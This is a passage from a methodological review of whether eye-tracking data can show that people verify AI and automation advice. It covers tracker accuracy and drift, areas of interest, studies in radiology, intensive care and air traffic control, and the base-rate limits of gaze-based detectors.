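Brunyé and colleagues describe how Kundel and Nodine later revised their account because expert radiologists seemed to detect cancer on a mammogram in an initial impression of the whole image, before scanning it. That impression has limits, however. Van De Luecht and Reed report that looking more than five degrees away from a nodule on a chest X-ray contributed little to finding it, and that the useful distance on CT images was only 2.7 degrees. In one CT study, readers whose gaze stayed more than 50 pixels from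 a nodule had less than a 1% chance of detecting it.

### When a missing look is strong evidence

Defenders of eye tracking can reply that people can't read fine print, such as a footnote or a drug dose, with peripheral vision. If a person accepted a recommendation without ever looking at the footnote that contradicted it, they didn't read the footnote, but looking at it wouldn't show that they had taken it in. For details like these, gaze is stronger evidence that a check didn't happen than that it did.

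Bayes' rule shows how large this asymmetry can be. Let *T* mean that the person took in the information and *N* that the tracker recorded no look at it. Then

$$P(T\mid N)=\frac{P(N\mid T)\,P(T)}{P(N\mid T)\,P(T)+P(N\mid \text{not }T)\,P(\text{not }T)}$$

Suppose a researcher initially sees a 50% chance that a radiologist took in a faint spot. If the radiologist did, the tracker would record a look 98% of the time. If not, it would still record one 40% of the time, because people often look without seeing. A recorded look raises the probability that the radiologist took in the spot to 71%, while the absence of one lowers it to 3%.

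The result changes for a flashing alarm. Suppose that people who notice the alarm look at it 70% of the time and people who don't notice it look there only 10% of the time, by chance. These figures are invented, like those for the faint spot:

| Information | Chance it was taken in, after a look | Chance it was taken in, after no look |
|---|---|---|
| Faint spot | 71% | 3% |
| Flashing alarm | 88% | 25% |

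For the alarm, the asymmetry is reversed, and a look is stronger evidence than a missing look. Few people look at the alarm without noticing it, but there is a real chance that someone who didn't look at it noticed it anyway. A researcher therefore can't apply one rule to a whole screen. A cockpit, for example, contains text that pilots must look at to read, large pointers whose rough position they can judge with peripheral vision, and warning lights they can notice almost wherever they are looking.

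A missing look is also weak evidence that someone failed to check if they could have checked another way. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment on ice forming on an aircraft's wings or tail, in which pilots could feel from the aircraft's movements that an aid's advice was wrong. A pilot who compared the advice with that feeling would have checked the advice without looking at any instrument. A radiologist might remember the spot from an earlier look at the same X-ray, and a doctor might check an AI's diagnosis by asking the patient a question. A researcher has to know that the evidence was available only in that place and at that time before treating a missing look as a missing check.

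The tracker must also be accurate enough to record the look. If the footnote is half a degree from the recommendation, or about five millimeters at a normal viewing distance, an ordinary calibration error can move every fixation on the footnote into the recommendation's area. Someone who read the footnote twice would then appear never to have looked at it.

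## The view that eye trackers are too coarse and costly for dense screens

On screens where people use automated aids, it is not unusual for a footnote to be half a degree of visual angle from a recommendation. A hospital record may show dozens of laboratory values in rows less than a centimeter apart, with an AI-generated summary of them directly above. Sceptics doubt that an eye tracker can show whether a physician looked at the recommendation or at the raw data beside it on such a screen. They also doubt that the answer would justify the price of the equipment and the hours of work.

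### Accuracy, precision, data loss and drift

Tracker accuracy is the average error found in validation, so a lower figure is better. Niehorster, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7*, report that laboratory error is usually about half a degree but varies considerably from one fixation to the next. In one of their studies, head-worn trackers had errors between 1.73 and 3.37 degrees.

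Precision is how closely repeated measurements agree while the eye stays still. One common measure is the spread of *n* recorded positions around their mean:

$$\text{STD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[(x_i-\bar{x})^2+(y_i-\bar{y})^2\right]}$$

A tracker is precise but inaccurate if it records a tight cluster of positions in the wrong place. Poor precision means the recorded positions jitter, which makes fixations harder to detect. It has less effect on which panel a fixation is assigned to, because each fixation's position is an average of the recorded positions.

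Data loss is the share of expected measurements that the tracker fails to deliver:

$$\text{data loss} = \left(1-\frac{\text{valid samples}}{\text{duration}\times\text{sampling rate}}\right)\times 100\%$$

Blinks alone can cause an eye tracker to lose up to about 10% of its data. Losses also depend on the device and the person. In *The effect of pupil size on data quality in head-mounted eye trackers*, the median loss was 0% for two of the devices compared, but a third device lost 26.7% of one participant's data in the dark. A short gap in the recording may hide a person's only glance at the raw data on the screen.

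Drift is a change in an eye tracker's error during a recording. Niehorster and colleagues list several causes, including people shifting in their seats, head-worn trackers slipping, and changes in pupil size. Most video trackers follow the center of the pupil, which can move slightly when the pupil widens, even if the eye hasn't turned. This could be a particular problem in radiology. If a dark X-ray sits beside a recommendation on a bright panel of text, the radiologist's pupils may change size as she looks from one to the other, so the error may differ between the two.

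### What one degree covers on a screen

At a viewing distance *d*, an angle θ covers a length on the screen of

$$s = 2d\tan\left(\frac{\theta}{2}\right)$$

At a viewing distance of 65 centimeters, one degree of visual angle covers 1.13 centimeters of the screen. A 27-inch widescreen monitor is about 59.8 centimeters wide, so at 1,920 pixels across it shows about 32 pixels per centimeter, or about 36 per degree. If lines of text are 24 pixels apart, one degree spans a line and a half, and a typical laboratory error of half a degree spans three quarters of a line. The head-worn trackers' errors would span 63 to 123 pixels, or roughly three to five lines.

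Suppose an AI system recommends a lower drug dose because a patient's kidneys are failing. The last line of its recommendation mentions a rising creatinine level, and the creatinine values are in the top row of the panel directly below. The two panels touch, so the middle of each line is 12 pixels, or 0.33 degrees, from the border. If the tracker records every fixation half a degree too high, it places every look at the creatinine values inside the recommendation, and the cross-check count is zero however often the physician looks back and forth between the two lines.

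Errors that vary from one fixation to the next can hide real cross-checks and create false ones. If the errors follow a bell curve and are equally likely in every direction, an average error of 0.5 degrees corresponds to a vertical standard deviation of about 0.4 degrees. The chance *p* that a fixation on either line is recorded on the wrong side of the border is then about 20%. Two physicians might each make ten fixations, with one alternating between the two lines and making nine cross-checks, and the other only rereading the recommendation and making none. If the errors are independent, each of the nine moves between fixations counts as a cross-check with probability $(1-p)^2+p^2$ for the first physician and $2p(1-p)$ for the second.

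| Physician | True cross-checks | Average recorded, panels touching | Average recorded, one-degree gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates between the lines | 9 | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| Only rereads the recommendation | 0 | 2.9 | 0.3 |

When the panels touch, the physician who never looked at the raw data appears to have checked it about three times. A gap of 1.1 centimeters between the panels nearly eliminates this miscount, provided the software assigns each fixation to the nearer panel. Real recordings usually combine a constant error with a varying one, so the miscount on a given screen could be larger or smaller than in this example.

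### Drawing areas of interest

Researchers can limit these errors by how they draw areas of interest. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 6* (Hooge, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) recommends a margin around each item at least as wide as the tracker's error, but dense screens often have no room for one. A row of laboratory values 24 pixels high needs a margin of 18 pixels above and 18 below, so its area of interest is 60 pixels high, or two and a half rows. The margins of neighboring rows then overlap, and a fixation in the overlap could belong to either row.

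A standard textbook gives a minimum size of 1 to 1.5 degrees, on the reasoning that an area one degree across can absorb an error of half a degree in any direction. But half a degree is only the average error, and many errors are larger. Suppose someone looks at the exact center of a circular area of radius *R*, and the errors follow a bell curve with an average distance of *m*. The share of fixations that the tracker places inside the area is

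$$P = 1-\exp\left(-\frac{\pi R^2}{4m^2}\right)$$

When *m* is 0.5 degrees, a circle one degree across captures only 54% of the fixations. The share rises to 83% at 1.5 degrees and 96% at two degrees.

A stricter published recommendation is 3.2 degrees, to capture 80%. Hooge and colleagues consider this too pessimistic, partly because it assumes that people look equally often at every part of an item, when they tend to look near its middle. The formula above assumes instead that they always look at the exact center, so the size a researcher needs probably lies between the two sizes.

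The best margin also depends on how far from an item people can look and still identify it. Similar items nearby make the item harder to identify, an effect known as crowding, so a large warning symbol on an empty background can have a wider margin than a potassium value in a table of similar numbers. Hooge and colleagues describe a quick test in which a person follows a pen tip as it moves away from an item and says when they can no longer identify the item.

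They also advise that areas should not overlap or share an edge, and that fixations outside every area should either get their own label or be assigned to the nearest area. For text, they recommend wide line spacing and margins above and below each line. Margins to the left and right of a word aren't possible because the neighboring words are there.

When content moves, the areas of interest have to move with it. A researcher can draw an area by hand on selected frames of a video and let software fill in the frames between, or use object recognition on every frame. Hooge and colleagues warn that automatic methods may produce areas that are too small given the tracker's error. On a scrolling page, software has to add the scroll distance to the vertical gaze position to find which line was there. If the page moves at 500 pixels a second and the scroll record is 0.2 seconds late, the calculated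 position is off by 100 pixels, or almost three degrees.

In a study that tests a hypothesis, researchers should define the areas of interest before they see the data, because otherwise they could move a border until the expected result appears. They can still use pilot recordings to measure the tracker's error and set the margins. Afterwards they can repeat the analysis with slightly larger and smaller areas. A finding about checking is weak if it disappears when a border moves by ten pixels.

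Readers can judge these choices only if papers report them. Many papers cite a long guideline by Kenneth Holmqvist and colleagues, but Holmqvist, Örbom and colleagues (2024), in *Retraction Note*, withdrew it because a number of its statements relied on two sources that should not have been used. The shorter checklist by Dunn, Alexander and colleagues (2023), in *Minimal reporting guideline for research involving eye tracking (2023 edition)*, has not been withdrawn, although it cites the retracted paper as its foundation. It covers calibration, measurement uncertainty, data processing and data loss, as well as viewing distance when a study reports positions on a screen. It omits areas of interest, so a paper can report every item without showing readers whether two panels touched.

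### An eye tracker on an intensive care record

In *Evaluation of eye tracking for a decision support application*, Visweswaran, King and colleagues (2021) at the University of Pittsburgh tested an eye tracker on a dense screen. They wanted to know whether gaze could show which items in a patient's record a physician considered relevant, so that software could learn to highlight similar items for other patients.

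Eleven critical care physicians reviewed the records of 178 intensive care patients in a prototype record system. A Tobii EyeX, a cheap tracker made for gaming, recorded their gaze about 60 times a second while they prepared to summarize each patient for morning rounds. The physicians then ticked the items they considered relevant. The researchers assumed that items looked at for longer were more relevant, and compared five ways of calculating looking time from the recordings.

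The best methods agreed with the physicians' ticks on 69% of items (accuracy). At best, 53% of the items classed as relevant from gaze had a tick (precision), and 48% of the items with a tick were classed as relevant (recall). These figures measure agreement with the physicians' judgments, so they are not comparable with an eye tracker's accuracy and precision, which are measured in degrees.

The 69% accuracy is little or no better than a program could achieve without an eye tracker. The method with that accuracy also had the 53% precision, so physicians must have ticked about a third of the items. A program that called every item irrelevant would therefore have been right for 67% to 69% of them.

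But the tracker did not cause every disagreement. A physician has to look at a potassium value to learn that it is normal and can be left out of the summary. Even a perfect tracker would record that look, and the method might then mark the value as relevant. To measure how much of the disagreement the tracker caused, the researchers would have needed to know where the physicians actually looked.

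Noisy data may also be good enough for some purposes. *Leveraging Eye Tracking to Prioritize Relevant Medical Record Data* (King, Cooper and colleagues, 2020) describes prediction models that the team trained on the gaze data. Visweswaran and colleagues report that these models did as well as models trained on the ticks. Random errors can average out over many patients, but not when a researcher asks whether one physician checked one value before accepting one recommendation.

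### Lines of text and head-worn trackers

Drift is especially troublesome when people read, because a small vertical error puts the recorded fixation on another line. *On the Validity and Benefit of Manual and Automated Drift Correction* (Al Madi, 2025) uses "drift" for any gap between true and recorded positions and describes four patterns. The fixations may scatter above and below the line, sit too high or low by a constant amount, slope away from the text towards one side of the screen, or stray further with each line down the page.

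Researchers often correct such recordings by hand, but they usually can't tell how accurate the corrections are because nobody knows where the reader was looking. To measure accuracy, Al Madi used artificial recordings made by adding distortions to fixations on known words. Experts restored the original positions significantly more accurately than the automatic methods, and novices did about as well as the best of those methods. Different people's corrections of real recordings also agreed closely.

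These results are encouraging for ordinary reading, but gaze data from checking may be harder to correct. Someone who compares an AI summary with its source jumps between distant lines and may read only half of each. A correction method designed for line-by-line reading could treat those jumps as errors and remove the eye movements that show checking.

Head-worn trackers also make it harder to identify what a person looked at, because they record gaze within video from a camera on the person's head. A cockpit gauge moves around in that video whenever the pilot's head turns. Hooge and colleagues cite a figure of nine minutes of work to match gaze to objects by hand for each minute of recording. Software can do this instead, for example by finding printed black-and-white markers near the instruments and using them to calculate where on the panel the person was looking.

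*Evaluating Automated Gaze Mapping Across Laboratory and Field Study Settings* (Vetter, Nauli and colleagues, 2025) compared three automated methods of this kind. In a 27-second screen recording with good lighting, the methods assigned 90% to 97% of the gaze data correctly. But this test had no eye-tracking error, because a mouse cursor stood in for the gaze. The methods agreed with manual assignment 70% to 72% of the time in a flight simulator and 14% to 77% of the time in a train driver's cab. Glare, changing light and head movements made it hard for the software to recognize the scene.

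The most reliable method in the cab needed a person to mark reference points first. It then took 17 minutes to process 28 minutes of video, compared with 104 minutes by hand. The least reliable method took 285 minutes of computing. Saving labor is of little use if the software records a driver's glance at a warning light as a glance at the speedometer.

### What a study costs

The price of the tracker is only part of the cost. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 3* (Nyström, Hooge and colleagues, 2025) advises buyers to ask whether the price includes software, service and support, because a laboratory that buys only the hardware has to spend time writing its own programs. Support can also end without warning, as it did when Apple bought the manufacturer SMI in 2017. Webcams avoid most of the equipment cost but are less accurate.

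Space adds to the cost of eye tracking. *From zero to lab* (del Rosario-Gilabert, García-Miquel and Vigué-Guix, 2026) recommends separate rooms for recording and control, with two computers in the control room. The guide is for laboratories that also record brain activity, so a team with one tracker under one monitor can manage with less.

Recording can be easy. According to Nyström and colleagues, a research assistant can collect high-quality data with some modern trackers after a five-minute introduction. Analyzing the recordings takes much longer, especially with head-worn trackers. Twenty half-hour sessions produce ten hours of video. Assigning the gaze in that video to areas of interest by hand would take 90 hours at nine minutes of work per minute of video, or about 35 hours at the pace in Vetter and colleagues' study.

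Researchers also lose participants whose eyes the tracker can't follow well. Glasses, contact lenses, eyelid shape and eyelashes can affect the recording, so these losses may not be random. If older radiologists are more likely to wear glasses, for example, a study could lose its most experienced readers.

Tracker error then makes the remaining sample less informative. In the example with touching panels, the error shrank the difference between the two physicians from nine cross-checks to about three. If the variation among physicians stayed the same, a study would need about eight times as many physicians, or 160 instead of 20, to detect the smaller difference equally well. Few hospitals could spare that many, and the Pittsburgh team had 11.

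### Asking questions the tracker can answer

Defenders of eye tracking can reply that most of these problems come from trying to tell which single line or value a person looked at. The 27-inch monitor in the earlier calculation is about 49 degrees wide when viewed from 65 centimeters. If an X-ray fills one half and the AI's recommendation the other, an error of half a degree matters only in a narrow strip along the border. *Blue or gold?*, a study of how people look at two versions of a medieval painting, judged its assignment of fixations to areas of interest reliable because the areas were 4.4 degrees across and the tracker's average error was 0.60 degrees.

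Researchers can also check the tracker's accuracy more than once. In *Altered interactive dynamics of gaze behavior during face-to-face interaction in autistic individuals*, the average error was 0.52 degrees before the conversations and 0.58 degrees after them, so there was little drift overall. But one participant's tracker can slip badly without changing the average much, so it is better to test each person between blocks of cases and recalibrate when the error exceeds a preset limit.

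Another option is to account for the tracker's error in the analysis. One of the Pittsburgh methods divided each gaze point among neighboring areas according to the tracker's known error. With a standard deviation of 0.4 degrees, for example, a point 0.1 degrees inside the recommendation would count as 60% recommendation and 40% raw data. This method found the largest share of the ticked items, 48%, but it didn't have the best accuracy or precision. It also can't correct an unmeasured constant offset.

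Larger panels and wider gaps also change the task. Moving the creatinine values away from the recommendation makes the recording clearer, but each check then takes more effort, so physicians may check less or rely more on memory. Results from a well-spaced experimental screen may therefore not hold for the crowded one in the hospital.

Researchers who make claims only about whole panels avoid this drawback, because they can leave the hospital's screen as it is and draw larger areas of interest. If the tracker was working properly and recorded no look at the laboratory panel, that is still strong evidence that the physician didn't read the creatinine values there. But if she did look at the panel, researchers can't tell from the recording whether she read the creatinine or the potassium in the row below.

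## Do gaze measures predict missed failures and wrong acceptances?

Even if a perfect tracker shows that a physician looked at the creatinine row twice before accepting the AI's dose, the researcher still has to show that the number of looks measures checking. If it does, physicians who look more often should catch more of the AI's mistakes and know more about the laboratory values than those who look less often. So far, gaze has predicted missed failures better than wrong acceptances.

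### What a gaze score should agree with

The most direct test is to plant errors in the aid's recommendations and see whether gaze predicts who catches them. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "reliance drills" for tests of whether people recognize mistakes in AI advice. But people can reject a planted error without checking it. Someone who rejects one recommendation in five at random will catch about a fifth of the planted errors, so the researcher also has to count how much correct advice each person rejects. Planted errors also have to be rare, so there are only a few catches or misses to predict for each person.

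Even a perfect measure of checking wouldn't predict every catch. Suppose people check 60% of recommendations, catch 80% of the mistakes they check and catch 10% of the others by luck. A researcher who knew exactly which recommendations people had checked could predict "caught" for those and "missed" for the rest, and would be right for 84% of the mistakes (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.9). Always guessing "caught" would be right for 52%. A gaze score that is right 75% of the time would be good in this example, but if people caught 75% of mistakes, it would be no better than always guessing "caught".

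Researchers can also ask people what the raw data showed, as the Berlin group did after the wrong diagnosis in its study. A physician who reports a normal creatinine level when it was high probably didn't take it in, but she may instead have read the value, found that it supported the recommendation and forgotten the number a minute later. Asking after every case reduces forgetting, but she soon learns to expect questions and studies the values more carefully than she would at work.

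A third approach is to have people think aloud. If the physician says "creatinine is up, so the lower dose makes sense" while she looks from one panel to the other, her words support the interpretation that she is checking. But talking can change where she looks. She may keep her eyes on a value while she explains it, or go back to the laboratory panel because she feels she should give a reason. Researchers can instead let her work in silence and then ask her to comment on a replay of her eye movements. Talking then can't affect her gaze, but seeing where she looked may lead her to describe a chance glance as a check. Recording some cases in silence and others with talking would at least show how much talking changes the scores.

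### Predicting who detects a failure

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center have studied people who monitor an automated system that sometimes fails, partly to find out whether eye tracking could help select pilots and controllers. *To look and (not) see* (Bruder, Weber and Hasse, 2016) found that people who detected a failure had moved their eyes differently from people who missed it. *What the eyes reveal* (Bruder and Hasse, 2020) reports a larger experiment, with 101 people, in which eye movements predicted about 75.6% of failure detections. People who detected a failure had looked at the relevant information more often and more intensively, especially just before and during the failure.

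Looks before the failure are better evidence than looks during it, because detection can cause the later looks: someone who notices that a gauge has gone wrong will naturally keep looking at it. The failures came at irregular intervals, which makes it less likely that people looked beforehand because they knew one was due. A researcher testing whether good monitoring leads to detection should leave out all looks after the failure begins, or at least those after the person's first look at the failed gauge.

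Hasse and Bruder (2017), in *Eye movement indicators for successful failure detection*, analyzed measures such as fixation counts, gaze durations and time to first fixation in different periods around a failure, and found that different measures mattered in different periods. This is plausible, since finding a failure and confirming it are different tasks. But a researcher who tries four measures in five periods makes 20 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold, on average one of them will look significant by chance. The best measures therefore need to be tested again on new people. Researchers can also define good monitoring beforehand. Bruder and Hasse (2019), in *Differences between experts and novices in the monitoring of automated systems*, developed a normative model for this purpose.

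Whether people notice a failure also depends on its type. A false alarm directs attention to the place where the person can discover the mistake, but a miss gives no such cue. In the experiment with three displays of differing reliability, participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019, *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*). A gaze score that predicts who recognizes a false alarm may not predict who notices a miss, so researchers should test it on each separately.

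Operators in real control rooms usually monitor in teams, so one operator may catch a failure because a colleague mentioned it. Gaze data alone would not show this. Bruder, Barzantny and Schulze Kissing (2018), in *Eye movements and verbal communication as indicators*, studied what teams said as well as where they looked.

### Sorting missed warnings by cause

Li, Li and Lyu (2025), in *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware*, tried to predict both whether a person would fail to respond to a warning and why. They trained 26 postgraduate students to recognize eight types of air traffic warning, and each student had to answer every question on a 25-question test correctly. The students then watched a 50-minute recording of simulated traffic and counted the aircraft that entered, took off and landed. As they watched, 189 warnings appeared for ten seconds each, and the students had to click a button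 to record the type of each one.

The researchers sorted the failures by combining gaze with the students' responses:

| Type of failure | Fixation on the warning? | Response | Number | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not looked at | No | None | 328 | 62% |
| Looked at but not noticed | Yes | None | 109 | 20% |
| Misinterpreted | Yes | Wrong type recorded | 95 | 18% |

The study is useful because it separates failures to look from failures after looking. In 38% of the failures, the student had fixated the warning, so a measure that counted any fixation as success would have missed those cases. None of the failures were omission errors in the strict sense, because the automated system reported the problem and the student missed the report. They also didn't involve verification, since the students didn't have to compare a warning with the traffic.

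The label "looked at but not noticed" is partly a guess. The researchers told students to report every warning they perceived, and inferred that a student who didn't report a warning hadn't noticed it. A student who noticed the warning, put off reporting it to finish counting aircraft, and then forgot would get the same label.

Li and colleagues then trained seven machine-learning programs to classify each response as correct or as one of the three types of failure. The inputs were pupil size, blinks, average saccade length, fixations on the warning area and the time to the first of those fixations. The best programs were right 74% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. The researchers also tried adding an input from the warning schedule, which was whether a warning had come immediately after another one. With this non-eye measure included, a random forest, which combines the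 votes of many decision trees, reached 80% precision and 79% accuracy.

Part of this success follows from the definitions. The researchers defined "not looked at" as having no fixation on the warning, and the number of fixations on the warning was one of the inputs, so it is no surprise that some programs recognized this type perfectly. If the random forest did so too, its accuracy on the other three types was about 72%, or about 65% without the warning schedule. Guessing among three types would give 33%, so the programs did learn to tell them apart, but with lower accuracy than the headline figure.

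Even this may not reflect awareness. The researchers analyzed eye movements up to the moment of recording for warnings that students recorded, and over the full ten seconds for warnings they didn't. To record a warning, students had to find a button in a separate part of the screen, which probably required a long saccade. The average saccade was longer when students recorded a warning, correctly or not, than when they looked at it and didn't respond. Saccade length was also the most useful input for recognizing "looked at but not noticed", so the program may have detected the eye movement towards the button. Analyzing only the first second after each student's first look at the warning would reduce this problem.

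Gaze did not differ significantly between correct and misinterpreted warnings, which were also the two types that the programs recognized least well.

The test data probably didn't come from new people either. Li and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation: they trained a program on four fifths of the data, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until each fifth had been used for testing. They don't report keeping each student's warnings together in one fifth. If they divided the warnings at random, the program had already trained on other warnings from nearly every student it was tested on. It could then learn, for example, that a student with a particular pupil size often misinterprets warnings, which wouldn't help with a new student.

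Li's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Seeing the Unseen Through Fixation Dynamics*, builds on this work by adding a category for people who respond to an alert without fixating it. The thesis also describes predicting failures from eye movements before the alert appears, with 78% accuracy, compared with 71% to 73% for existing sets of gaze measures. This is a fairer test than sorting failures afterwards, because the eye movements cannot include looks at the alert. It measures whether someone is in a state to notice the next alert, which may be more useful to a control room than an explanation of a past failure.

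### Predicting who accepts wrong advice

When an aid recommends something wrong, the person usually reads the recommendation and often looks at the evidence too, so gaze measures have to distinguish between people who looked at roughly the same things. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Eyes Can't Always Tell* with 54 people who judged whether factual claims were true or false. Each person read 12 claims with supporting evidence. Four came without AI advice, four with correct advice and four with incorrect advice matched to the correct version in length and format.

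On average, people made fewer fixations on the evidence when the advice was correct than when there was none, and they looked at the evidence more when the advice was incorrect than when it was correct. Correct and incorrect advice looked alike, so people must have noticed at least some of the conflicts between the advice and the evidence. The result resembles the Berlin finding that students who caught a wrong diagnosis spent longer on readings that contradicted it.

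To predict individual decisions, Sun and colleagues trained programs on data from 53 people and tested them on a 54th, repeating this until each person had been the one tested. They warn that testing a program on people whose data was used in training often overestimates its accuracy, because the program can rely on stable habits such as reading speed. Using gaze alone, most of the programs predicted whether a person's answer was correct with about 79% accuracy. Sun and colleagues conclude that eye movements carry robust information about whether a decision is correct.

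The numbers don't support that conclusion. People answered correctly in 78% of cases without AI, 77% with correct advice and 82% with incorrect advice, which is 79% overall. A program that always predicted a correct answer, without using gaze data, would also have scored 79%.

A better guide is the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the chance that a program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect program would score 1. The gaze-only programs scored between 0.49 and 0.62 on all cases together, and between 0.46 and 0.61 on the cases with incorrect advice. Adding people's background, experience with AI and general trust in technology gave scores of 0.49 to 0.58 for incorrect advice. When tested on people who weren't in their training data, the programs could hardly predict who would be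 misled.

This is weak evidence that gaze can't predict wrong acceptances, because the experiment produced so few of them. When the advice was incorrect, about 39 of 216 answers (18%) were wrong, which is less than one per person. Without any advice, people were wrong in 22% of cases, so some of the 39 mistakes probably had nothing to do with the AI. The programs' inputs included the number and length of fixations and saccades in each area, but not the transitions between the advice and the evidence. Counting those transitions, the most relevant measure, might have improved the predictions.

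### Why agreement with an AI is not error

Cao and Huang (2022), in *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, related gaze to how far people agreed with an AI. People looked at a picture of a structure made of 15 colored cubes and filled in a four-by-four grid to show how it would look from above or below. An AI's suggested grid appeared after they had filled in four squares. The researchers analyzed 347 trials from 35 people and measured the share of looking time that went to the suggestion.

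People who spent a larger share of the time looking at the suggestion agreed with it more, with a correlation of 0.19 for both views. Gaze share therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in agreement (0.19² = 0.036), though Cao and Huang call the correlation strong. Gaze share didn't differ significantly between people whose AI was always right and people whose AI made major mistakes in every trial, and it wasn't related to their trust ratings.

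Even a high correlation wouldn't show that gaze predicts errors, because agreeing with an AI is a mistake only when the AI is wrong. When people practiced without the AI, they got 99% of squares right for the view from above. Someone that accurate would agree with a perfect AI on almost every square without looking at its suggestion.

Agreement is also hard to interpret in the group with the worst AI. Its suggestions were right for about 49% of squares, so a person who solved every puzzle perfectly would still agree with about 49% of them. People in this group agreed with 55%. Most of their agreement could therefore have come from squares that the AI got right, and only the rest might reflect people copying its mistakes. A study of wrong acceptances would have to count agreement only on squares that the AI got wrong.

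Participants' written comments about their strategies also change how the gaze measure should be interpreted. Of the 24 who mentioned the AI, 18 described solving the puzzle themselves and then comparing their answer with the suggestion. For them, a long look at the AI's grid was part of a check, although the study treats it as a sign of reliance. These comments are a simple version of the think-aloud test, without the talking that could have changed where people looked.

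Cao, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Eyes are the Windows to AI Reliance*, used the same recordings to predict agreement before people had finished. They tested the model on nine people whose trials they hadn't used to train it. Halfway through the task, the typical error was about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly three of the 16 squares. The best predictor was how well the person's early answers matched the AI's suggestion, and gaze added less. The researchers chose the model's inputs using all the trials, including those of the nine test participants, so the test wasn't completely independent. They acknowledge that the model predicts reliance, but not whether that reliance is inappropriate, and that people may look at a suggestion because they distrust it.

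Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RelEYEance*, came closer to measuring checking. In a monitoring task with AI alarms, they looked for gaze patterns that indicate verification. These patterns distinguished people who relied on the AI too much, too little or appropriately, and were related to task performance. Their model also detected over- and under-reliance in a second study. Gaze may be a better measure here than in a task where everyone reads the same paragraph, because an alarm gives people a definite place to check and little time to do it.

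### Why most warnings from a good detector could be false

Suppose someone builds a detector that uses gaze to flag unchecked errors, meaning decisions in which a person accepted wrong advice without checking it. It flags 80% of unchecked errors (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 80% of all other decisions alone (its specificity). No study described above shows that gaze can do this for wrong acceptances by new people. If unchecked errors make up 5% of decisions, then out of 1,000 decisions:

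- 50 are unchecked errors, and the detector flags 40 of them.
- 950 are not, and the detector flags 190 of them by mistake.

Only 40 of the 230 flags are right, or about 17%. By Bayes' rule, that share depends heavily on how common unchecked errors are:

| Unchecked errors among all decisions | Flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 4% |

The same detector would look excellent in an experiment where half of the decisions were unchecked errors. If only 5% were, it would need a specificity of about 96% for half of its flags to be correct. How many false flags people can tolerate depends on what a flag triggers, since a brief reminder is less disruptive than a report to a supervisor.

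In the air traffic study, Li and colleagues tested their programs on roughly equal numbers of each type of response, so "looked at but not noticed" made up about a quarter of the test cases. The random forest found 77% of these cases and was right 85% of the time when it gave this label. But only 109 of the 4,914 warnings in the whole experiment, or 2.2%, were of this type. If the random forest mislabeled other warnings at the same rate as in the balanced test, only about 27% of its "looked at but not noticed" labels would be right in the full experiment.

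A detector that is unreliable for single decisions could still help estimate how common unchecked errors are. In the example with 1,000 decisions, it flags 23%. A hospital that knows the sensitivity and specificity are both 80% can subtract the 20% that the detector would flag if there were no unchecked errors. Dividing the remaining 3% by 0.6 gives the true rate of 5%. But this works only if the hospital knows the specificity very precisely. If the specificity were actually 78% and the hospital still assumed 80%, the detector would flag 24.9% of decisions and the same calculation would give a rate of about 8%.

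## How AI marks change where radiologists and endoscopists look

Many AI systems for medical images draw a box or circle around each suspicious spot. Because a box draws the radiologist's eyes, her eye movements over the rest of the X-ray are better evidence of checking than her looks at the box. An unmarked area is in effect advice that nothing there is suspicious, and she can verify that advice only by searching the area. If the box helps her find one spot faster, she may have more time for this search. But she may also stop once she has dealt with the box, and overlook a nodule that the AI system missed.

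### When the marks appear

If AI marks are on the image from the start, the radiologist should look at a marked spot sooner, but she may never search the whole image herself. If the marks appear only after she has read the image unaided, her first search should look normal, and her gaze should then jump from mark to mark. But reading twice takes longer, and a radiologist who knows that marks are coming may search less carefully at first. A score for the whole image doesn't show her where to look, so it should mainly affect how long she searches.

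Pesapane advises trainees to form their own reading before they open the AI output (*What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*). Older studies of computer-aided detection (CAD), most of them with non-radiologists or with systems that predate modern AI, give this advice some support. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked people's eyes as they looked for targets in noisy artificial images. People with CAD searched a smaller area than people without it, as Gommers (2026) notes in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*. In one of the two experiments, they also missed more of the unmarked targets. Klein and colleagues found that CAD improved performance but led to fewer eye movements and shorter searches.

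Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020) tested whether people search less when they expect CAD marks. Non-experts searched artificial mammogram-like images, and in one condition the marks appeared after their first search. They covered less of the image in that first search than when they expected no marks, but they didn't find significantly fewer of the targets that CAD left unmarked.

Gommers's thesis includes a direct test of timing with professionals. Nine Dutch screening radiologists read 150 mammograms three times, with the order of the conditions randomized. They read them once without AI, once with a risk category shown immediately and marks on request, and once with everything shown from the start. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI system had scored badly, meaning cancers with low scores and healthy women with high ones. They measured accuracy by AUC, on which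 guessing would score 0.5:

| Cases | No AI | Marks on request | Marks from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI score right (102) | 0.899 | 0.967 | 0.970 |
| AI score wrong (48) | 0.383 | 0.230 | 0.213 |

Readers did better with the AI system when it was right and worse when it was wrong, and the timing of the marks made no significant difference. An AUC below 0.5 means readers usually rated the healthy women as more suspicious than the women with cancer. They did so even without AI, so the cases the AI system got wrong also misled people.

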